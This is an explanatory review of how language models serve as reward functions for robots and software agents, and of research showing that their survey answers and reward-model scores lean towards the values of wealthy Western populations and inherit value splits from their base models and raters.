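# Cultural and linguistic narrowness in the human priors of language-model rewards

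## Language models as reward functions, and the human knowledge they bring

A language-model reward is a numerical training signal for an artificial agent, based on a language model's judgement of what the agent did. The prompted version of the method dates from 2023, and by 2026 researchers were training both robots and software agents on rewards from models. Engineers use these rewards when they cannot easily write down what good behaviour is, and they rely on the model for a working notion of what people want. That notion comes from text and pictures that some people produced, and often from the judgements of a limited group of raters, so it may fit other people less well.

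### Agent, policy and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains these terms with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, the policy settles on heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone, although the designer wrote only the reward and not that rule.

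That reward takes one line of code, but most of what people want from a machine can't be written so briefly. For example, a household robot might be told to "Clear the table after dinner". If a programmer awards a point for every plate that reaches the kitchen, the robot might learn to take plates from people who are still eating. The programmer can add a penalty for that, and another for pouring soup down the sink, but the list has no obvious end. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written rewards for real robots as brittle and slow to develop through trial and error. The usual alternative, having a person label each attempt, takes too much labour for general use.

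Manners are even harder to specify in a reward function. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Design with Language Models* that it is not obvious how to write a reward function for a "versatile" negotiator. They gave a language model three example negotiations with short explanations, and found that a conventional classifier needed hundreds more labelled examples to judge negotiations as accurately.

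### A judge model that answers yes or no

Kwon and colleagues introduced the prompted form with GPT-3, a general language model that they used without further training. Their prompt has four parts. For the table robot, the first might say that a robot works in a family home. The second gives the user's objective, as a phrase or a few examples, and might say that the family wants the table cleared after dinner. The third describes the episode: the robot took away four plates, two of them while guests were still talking, put the leftover rice in the bin and wiped the table. The fourth asks whether the robot did what the family wanted. A small program turns "yes" into a reward of 1 and "no" into 0, the learning algorithm updates the policy, and the robot tries again.

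The family gave no instruction about rice and did not define the end of dinner, which could be the last mouthful or the moment when the guests stand up. The judge model still has to output "yes" or "no", so it settles these points using its human prior, the assumptions about human values, norms and behaviour that a model brings from its training before anyone tells it about the task. Kwon and colleagues consider this prior the method's great advantage. They write that training on internet-scale text lets models capture "meaningful commonsense priors about human behavior".

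One of their comparisons tested what the model does without a stated objective. They described simple two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked the model which outcomes satisfied a goal such as equality or the greatest total welfare. In a control condition they left the goal out, and the model still produced labels. These matched the intended goal 19 per cent of the time on average, against 61 per cent with the goal stated. Agents trained on the goal-free labels reached a suitable outcome in 54 per cent of cases, against 88 per cent with the goal stated. The 54 per cent is weak evidence of good guessing, since each game has only four outcomes and several may qualify, but the experiment does show that the model can supply a reward even when no one specifies an objective. The labels may have drawn on the model's training text. Accuracy fell for most goals when the researchers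 shuffled which payoffs belonged to which moves, and they suspect that the familiar versions of the games were in that text.

The reward also depends on the written account of the episode. In this design, a hand-written program converts the episode into text, so the judge model never receives details that the programmer thought unimportant, such as an elderly guest still eating.

### A reward model trained on comparisons

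Raters often find it easier to compare two attempts than to score one. Suppose a rater watches one recording in which the robot waits until everybody has left the table, and another in which it takes each plate as soon as the plate is empty. The rater picks one, and many thousands of such picks make up the preference data. Engineers then take a language model, called the base model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to score the picked attempt higher than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, for text, the base model is often the same model that the reward will later train. For the robot, engineers would need either a written transcript of each recording or a base model that accepts video.

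The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry formula. In words: the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. In symbols, with r for the score,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a single score means little. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

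The formula assumes that all raters share one underlying standard of quality and treats each pick as a noisy reading of it. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the robot that waits and 30 per cent prefer the one that clears as people finish, the best-fitting scores put waiting ahead by about 0.85 points in every home, including the homes of the 30 per cent. A settled disagreement between two groups of households therefore produces the same scores as indecision shared by the whole population.

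*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the robotics work, describes a method in which a vision-language model (a model trained on images together with text) makes the comparisons instead of a person, and a separate reward model learns from them. The human prior then enters through both the model that compares and the base model that learns to score.

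### A vision-language model that scores images

Some designers skip the written account and compute the reward from the robot's camera image. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) does this with CLIP, a family of models that learned from images paired with captions. For the table robot, a designer would write a caption for the goal, such as "a cleared dining table", and several captions for other states, such as "a table laid for dinner" or "dishes piled in a sink". One half of the model turns the camera image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for each caption. A program then measures how closely the image matches each caption and converts the matches into probabilities that add up to one. If the goal caption's probability passes a fixed threshold, the robot receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives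 0.

Baumli and colleagues tried this in a simulated house, where agents had to find, lift and place objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they had to open apps. Larger vision-language models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents, though a gap remained between the reward agents collected and their true success. The caption "Screenshot of [app] on Android" also trained better agents than "Open [app]", which the researchers attribute to captions in the training data tending to describe what a picture shows rather than give orders.

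So the human prior here consists of the photographs people take and the captions they write. In the home of a family that eats from a cloth on the floor, the camera may never record a scene that looks much like "a cleared dining table". Zhang and colleagues also observe a plainer difficulty, which is that similar images can mean different things at different points in a task. A bare table looks the same before dinner as after it. They conclude that raw scores from untuned models are "better understood as a semantic prior" than as a calibrated measure of progress.

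### From the reward to the policy

Whatever produces the score, training uses it to change the policy. When the agent starts out as a pretrained model, engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from that starting model, because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour of the kind it has already met. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. In words: the probability of a behaviour is proportional to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by an exponential of its reward. In symbols, for behaviour y in situation x, with π₀ for the starting model,

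$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here β is one divided by the weight of the penalty, so a larger β makes the reward count more. (Rafailov and colleagues, like Lambert, use β for the penalty weight, so for them a larger β keeps the agent closer to its initial behaviour.) Suppose the robot at first waits and clears early equally often, and waiting scores 0.85 points more. If β is 1, the trained robot waits at 70 per cent of dinners.

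Because of this multiplication, a behaviour to which the starting model gives no probability stays at zero, however high its reward. A pretrained agent therefore inherits assumptions about people from both its earlier training and the reward. Baumli and colleagues trained agents that began with random policies, and agents like these have to get human knowledge from outside, chiefly through the reward.

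### Judges and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

The method is still uneven for physical robots. Lee and colleagues had 22 vision-language models score 2,831 robot episodes for progress on a scale from 1 to 5, and no model did well across all the tasks. In their simulations, robots tended to perform better when the reward model was more accurate (a correlation of 0.83). They also trained a reward model that taught a real robot more successfully than a Google robotics model did, with results closer to those from human-provided rewards. The progress scores don't measure whether the robot went about its task in a way the household would find acceptable.

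For agents that work in text, much recent work replaces the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *AutoRubric* (2025) argues that a single overall score is prone to bias and that two equal scores may represent work of quite different quality. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a judge model decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the total divided by the highest possible score. A rubric for the table robot might give 3 points for bringing every plate to the kitchen, 1 for wiping the table, and minus 2 for taking a plate from someone still eating. A robot that did all three would earn 2 of 4 possible points, a reward of 0.5.

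Some training now relies heavily on such scorers. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that writes research reports, and a judge model trained on rubrics was the primary source of reward in one stage of its large-scale training. The developers found that rubric quality often mattered more than the judge model's strength for agreement with human experts. Judging can also be inexpensive. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a different system, reports about $12 in judging costs for 50 training steps, though the tasks were single-turn instructions with expert-curated criteria.

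Language models increasingly write the criteria as well. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) has a model write a rubric from the task description, score the agent's work step by step and turn the scores into preference pairs for training. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79. In *TRCA* (2026), a model writes all the criteria before training begins, and no judge runs afterwards. The human prior therefore enters earlier. If a model given "Clear the table after dinner" writes the criterion "removes empty plates promptly", that criterion sets, before the robot starts work, when dinner counts as over. The family can at least read a written criterion and remove it.

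### Whose common sense

Most gaps in an instruction are harmless. Hardly any household wants its plates on the floor, and a model that fills such gaps lets people write shorter instructions. More detailed instructions help with other gaps, although Zhang and colleagues warn that language leaves more unspecified as tasks grow longer and involve more interaction. The difficulty lies in the gaps that people fill differently, such as whether clearing plates early is attentive or rude, whom to serve first, and what counts as waste.

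Psychology has faced a similar problem. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that experimenters had drawn conclusions about people in general from those in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. They also argued that the usual participants, Western college students, are outliers on many behavioural tasks. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs report in *Psychology's Weird Problems* (2023) that the make-up of samples has hardly changed since.

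To test whether language models have a similar tilt, researchers most often compare their answers with those in the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks people in about a hundred countries the same questions about their values. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map condenses the survey's answers into two axes. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and family authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and personal choice. Each country is a point on the map, and researchers can place a model on it by asking the model the same questions.

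The base model, the raters, the reward and the training on that reward all come between a position on that map and how a robot behaves at a dinner table, and a bias could grow, shrink or vanish at any of these steps. When a language model fills in what the instruction leaves out, whose norms does the agent end up following, and do they suit the people it serves?

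## Whose answers language models resemble

Language models' answers to survey questions resemble those of people in rich Western countries more than those of people elsewhere. Studies have reported this since 2023, and most of the newer ones find it in models developed in China too. Researchers have established the direction of this bias much more firmly than its exact size.

### How to compare a model with a country

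The human answers used for comparison usually come from the World Values Survey. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave covered 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and over 50 language versions of the questionnaire. Researchers tell the model to reply with only a number or one of the listed answers, and repeat each question many times because the replies vary.

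Researchers then measure how far the model's answers are from each country's. Some use the cultural map, which is based on ten of the survey's questions (on topics such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride), and take the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's. Others keep all the questions separate and calculate how closely the model's pattern of high and low answers follows a country's. Both methods compare the model with a national average, so neither can show whether it resembles one part of that country more than another.

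### The resemblance to WEIRD societies

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT each of the survey's questions 1,000 times, to match the size of a national sample. They compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

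Their best-known figure is a correlation of −0.70, and it takes two steps to calculate. For each country, Atari and colleagues first correlated the average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables, which gives one number for how closely GPT resembles that country. They then compared these numbers with a published measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The −0.70 therefore relates a country's resemblance to GPT to its cultural distance from the United States: the greater the distance, the weaker the resemblance. (In the abstract they attach the figure to cognitive tasks, but in the results it comes from the survey answers alone.)

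Resemblance to GPT also correlated positively with national income per head and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, at 0.85 in both cases. This makes it hard to tell whether GPT's answers follow American culture in particular or the values of wealthy countries in general. GPT's answers were not typically Western either, since they were an outlier among all the human populations on two of the main dimensions that the researchers extracted from the data.

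One of two further tests that did not measure values is the triad task, in which a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that go together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies choose by category more often than people elsewhere. Among 31 populations, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from visitors to one website, so these averages may not describe whole countries.

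The researchers also asked GPT to list ways "an average person" might complete a sentence beginning "I am". It tended to list personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, whereas people in less WEIRD societies more often mention family ties and social roles. The comparison is loose because the human participants were describing themselves rather than an average person. Still, this test is the closest to a judge model's work, since a judge given no description of the household must also rely on some assumption about an average person.

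### What cultural prompting changed

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses only the ten cultural-map questions but compares successive models from one developer. The version published in 2024 covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Tao and colleagues told each model it was "an average human being" and, for all but GPT-3, averaged its answers over ten wordings of that instruction.

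All five models leaned towards self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4-turbo more traditional, with no trend over time. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan.

Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, telling the model it was an average person born and living in a named country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories by about a third, but the effect was very uneven.

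| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance without a country | With the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to local people's answers for 71 per cent of countries. GPT-4o's default answers were accurate for Finland, but naming the country made them about as inaccurate as the default answers were for the average country. An engineer who adds "this family lives in Finland" to a judge model's prompt could therefore move its verdicts further from Finnish views, and would need local data to find out. Tao and colleagues also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use.

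### Differences within one country

A country's average also hides differences of class, education, age and politics. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls. They recorded the probability each model gave to every option, to compare its spread of answers with each group's.

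The score is 1 when the model's distribution of answers matches the group's, and it falls as more probability has to move farther along the answer scale to make them match. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount" on a four-point scale, while the model puts all its probability on "a great deal". Half of that probability must move one step. The largest possible move is three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

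Models trained only on internet text gave answers closest to those of Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The similarity score for davinci, which had no feedback training, was 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708, so its answers were closer to those of the higher earners.

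These income gaps are small, much smaller than the drop in every group's score. Scores dropped because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, while people in any group disagree. A similar model from AI21 Labs kept the same income pattern as the company's untuned models, so training on human feedback doesn't always shift a model towards the views of the wealthy.

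Every model matched the views of some groups poorly, including people over 65, the widowed and those who often attend religious services. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as members of a given group, most matched that group slightly better, but the gaps between groups remained. The models' answers were also not politically consistent across topics, and even the more liberal models were closest to conservatives on religion.

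All nine models are now several generations old, and newer ones don't share one political leaning. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Gemini leaned right and GPT left. Uneven accuracy has been more persistent. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained models on the known opinions of Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters, but the models still predicted centrist and right-wing profiles less accurately. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews the field and reports that human answers are still more diverse than models' answers.

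### Newer models, and models developed in China

The closest replication of the cultural-map result is by Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They tested twelve models, mostly small open ones but also GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten, including four developed in China, fell in the self-expression half, and their average lay only 0.39 units from the average Tao and colleagues reported. However, that half covers a large area, and the ten were widely scattered within it.

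*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people in both countries. The models and people answered a questionnaire on moral values and 19 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. On both sets, the models as a whole resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the survey questions, similarity (maximum 1) was about 0.30 lower for Chinese participants than for American ones, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller in models made in China. Asking in Chinese or assigning the models a Chinese nationality narrowed the gap slightly.

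The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because nationality does not separate its human participants well. The average Chinese answer was slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Still, Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned towards the Americans more than the average Chinese answer did.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports a similar result using Geert Hofstede's survey of national cultures, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Telling the model in English to answer as a Chinese person improved its match with China by 29.8 per cent, but no combination of language and prompt tested brought DeepSeek's own models closer to China than to the United States.

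Other studies disagree about particular models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used statements from debates and found that Alibaba's Qwen matched China on all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek resembled the United States in its low acceptance of hierarchy. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) also found Qwen less tied to WEIRD values than GPT-4. Yet the models Haslett and colleagues tested included two versions of Qwen. A model's results seem to depend a good deal on the questions asked.

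### Advice and everyday manners

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on personal dilemmas rather than giving them survey questions, which few users ask. The ten dilemmas, which included an arranged marriage and a career that one's parents oppose, were posed in seven languages for users from ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. On workplace questions the difference reversed, and the models advised more deference to a manager than the surveys would suggest.

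The size of these gaps is not reliable. Two other language models scored the advice and agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and the human benchmark for each dilemma was a single survey question, which for arranged marriage was about attitudes to divorce. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text. But the model could also have produced this result by giving everyone the same advice, because Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries.

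Separate evidence suggests that models' information about countries goes out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed models' answers for each country and survey wave on the cultural map, and found them accurate about differences between countries but unreliable about changes within a country over time.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) may be the most relevant study for a robot that has to behave appropriately at a dinner table. It had models predict how people in various societies would rate the appropriateness of behaviour in 150 everyday scenarios. The models underestimated how much the ratings vary between societies and partly misrepresented how they vary. Most of the human respondents were students, but telling the models this barely improved their predictions. A model that places a country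 well on two broad axes can evidently still predict its everyday norms poorly.

### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that such results may reflect the questionnaire more than the model. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the layout, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the answer's full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data.

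The researchers also had models judge job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences changed on three of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions when they rated each letter separately instead of comparing two, and on three when they had to give reasons first. Engineers choose between these same options when they set up a judge model for rewards, so they may be changing its cultural preferences without intending to.

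Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by country. GPT-4o chose a neutral answer in every comparison when one was allowed, but a ranking of countries appeared when that option was removed. The judge model that Kwon and colleagues used for rewards could return only "yes" or "no", so it might produce a firm verdict on early plate-clearing where it would otherwise have expressed no preference.

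Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models. For each model and question, they added the spread over repeated runs to the spread over 30 rewordings of the instruction, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The noise was larger in 42 per cent of cases. Changing the tone of the instruction moved one model by 2.4 units on their map, roughly the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

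That ratio shows whether the questions can be used to distinguish one model from another, not whether models as a group differ from people in Jordan. If all models gave the same un-Jordanian answer, the spread between them would be zero and the ratio would be very poor. A poor ratio is therefore not evidence against the shared tilt. Nguyen and Ahmad found the tilt themselves, and on average the friendly and combative tones they used pushed models further towards self-expression. Haslett and colleagues found it after removing any general tendency to give high or low ratings, and it also appears in the triad task and in personal advice.

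More specific findings are less reliable because they depend too much on wording. These include GPT-4o's answers being closest to Finland's, small differences between models, and answers to single questions. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they reordered the options and changed the prompt, but the income gaps are small and come from old models.

Khan and colleagues are more pessimistic about cultural prompting than Tao and colleagues. Even with an optimised prompt, models told to answer for a country were on average 1.94 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Both findings can be true, because a model's average position on two axes can move towards Jordan's while its 180 separate answers remain unlike any country's. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

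Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns only a probability for each option, which makes it attractive as a judge. Its answers for Saudi and American personas were almost perfectly repeatable, and the overall difference between the two nationalities was in the right direction, but the difference on long-term orientation, one of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, was reversed.

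### Where the tilt may come from

None of these studies isolates a cause. The usual explanation starts with who writes the training text. Atari and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. People who are offline or cannot read contribute little text, and English dominates what the rest produce. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that models absorb the assumptions of the mostly English web text they learn from. This is hard to check against each language's actual share of the training data, since OpenAI, for one, has disclosed little about the data for its models after GPT-3.

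The evidence on this explanation is mixed. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* found the weakest tilt in BLOOM, which had extensive multilingual training. Nguyen and Ahmad cite AceGPT and Qwen as counterexamples. AceGPT had additional training on Arabic text, but it is a poor test because it refused to answer the question about national pride and so has no position on the map. Qwen is a better test. It learned from a great deal of Chinese text and still falls in the self-expression half of the map, although Nguyen and Ahmad questioned it only in English. When Haslett and colleagues questioned Chinese models in Chinese, most of the gap remained. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* suggests that some Chinese developers may be building for international users.

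Translation complicates the measurements. A Jordanian respondent answers the survey in Arabic, while most of these studies question the model in English, so some of the distance between their answers may come from the wording. Asking in the local language doesn't reliably help. Asseri and Asseri found that JEV reproduced 87 per cent of the Saudi–American difference in English but only 62 per cent in Arabic, mainly because of the language of the questions. In Jeripity Venkata's study, using the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Language is also a rough guide to country, since Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries.

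Training on human feedback is another possible explanation. Tao and colleagues suggest it may explain why GPT-3.5-turbo moved so far towards secular values. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the Americans whose answers OpenAI's tuned models resembled had much in common with the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65.

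## How a reward model takes values from its base model and its raters

A reward model starts out as a copy of its base model and then learns from comparisons made by raters. Its values can come from the base model's training text or from the raters, and its scores don't show which. Developers have built reward models from existing language models for years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made the reward model for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, from a version of GPT-3. When researchers more recently kept the comparisons the same and changed only the base model, the resulting reward models ranked values differently.

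### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model outputs only a number, so researchers have to infer its values from its scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by having reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a fragment of code. Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000. Sorting the tokens by score ranks every possible answer from best to worst.

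They did this for ten openly available reward models, all built on Gemma or Llama and chosen from the leaderboard of the RewardBench benchmark. The rankings differed a great deal, even between models from the same developer. One developer had used the same preference data for a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how their rankings differed.

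Other patterns may have come from the preference data. Several models gave very low scores to the names of social groups, such as "Jews" and "homosexuals". One Gemma-based model scored "blacks" at −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If raters keep rejecting insulting answers that mention a group, the reward model may learn to penalise the mention as well as the insult.

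### Agency and communion

The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" came from one question and a few words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it more thoroughly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using psychologists' lists of agency words, which concern a person's own goals (such as freedom, success and ability), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as love, family and friendship). They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how highly each model ranked the two kinds of word.

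When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. Psychologists call this a medium effect, and two groups that differ by this much still overlap heavily. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

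Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to Gemma-based models, and still have more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models.

A second word list covers five kinds of moral concern. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed as expected when the question was about the worst thing, so the other four results are less certain.

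The researchers then looked for the same split in the language models themselves. They recorded the probability that small versions of Gemma and Llama gave to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer. The split appeared both in the instruction-following versions, from which developers build reward models, and in the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text. It therefore existed before anyone trained a reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) offered an earlier hint of this, reporting that the gender biases of its trained assistants correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models.

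### The difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also measured the split by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. This follows from the formula for the trained policy, in which the probability of an answer is its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Anyone who knows the probabilities before and after training can work backwards to the reward. Dividing the second probability by the first and taking the logarithm gives

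$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two models, x is the question and y is the answer. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Christian and colleagues put β in front of the logarithm instead of 1/β, which changes only the scale. The formula gives the reward that would have turned the first model into the second, even if nobody trained one into the other. Researchers call this an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues used the same relation to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

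Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10 per cent of the time and "Love" 40 per cent, and Llama does the reverse. With β at 1, the log ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's is about 1.39 for "Freedom" and −1.39 for "Love", so a reward that turned Gemma into Llama would have to favour "Freedom" over "Love".

A very rare token can have a large log ratio even though neither model would ever give it as an answer. If a fragment of code has a one-in-a-billion chance under Gemma and a one-in-a-million chance under Llama, its log ratio is 6.9, far above that of "Freedom". The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" then scores about 0.35 and the fragment almost zero. To check this measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure identified all ten.

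When they applied it to the real models, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". The lowest was a piece of formatting, and the second-lowest was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly widened as the models got larger, so the split is not limited to small models.

### How much preference data removes the difference

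Other people had trained the reward models in these comparisons, possibly in different ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model and trained both on the same preference data with identical settings. The amount of data was of the same order of magnitude as open-source developers use. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps to track how it changed.

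When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". Each model moved towards the other, as one would expect if the comparisons were shifting both towards the same values.

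The researchers also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, and concluded that mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama takes roughly 100,000 or more. The source of the comparisons mattered little. The 100,000 figure is a rough guide, since it comes from models of two and three billion parameters and from one pair of values.

It also failed for a third base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons and seemed, if anything, to grow during training on the 77,000-comparison set.

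The gap was also striking in two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may preserve its values too. The case shows that a large amount of preference data does not guarantee that the base model's influence disappears, but it can't show whether the method or the base model explains the gap.

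### What the inheritance does not establish

The experiments don't support equating agency with individualism and communion with collectivism, or concluding that reward models inherit Western values. Gemma and Llama lean different ways, although both come from American companies, Google and Meta. Qwen's lean towards communion might reflect its Chinese training text, but Gemma leans the same way, and the three models differ in much besides culture. The researchers asked their questions in English and did not compare the scores with the values of people in any country.

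Because the design compares base models with one another, it can only detect values on which they differ. If Gemma, Llama and Qwen all shared a Western assumption about family life, all the reward models could inherit it and the measured gap would be zero. Language models share a Western tilt in their survey answers, and reward models take values from their base models, so reward models probably inherit the tilt too, but Christian and colleagues did not measure this.

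The reliance on short answers is another limitation, because preferring the word "Love" is quite different from judging whether a robot should take a guest's plate. The 2025 study did find similar patterns in longer answers, which is somewhat reassuring. Christian and colleagues also did not train any policies on their reward models, so their evidence covers only the scores.

### Who the raters were

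Early published preference datasets came from small groups of hired raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45 per cent of the raters who answered a survey were American and 30 per cent were Filipino. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). Only 19 answered Ouyang and colleagues' demographic survey, of whom 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Most of the 19 were young and had a university degree.

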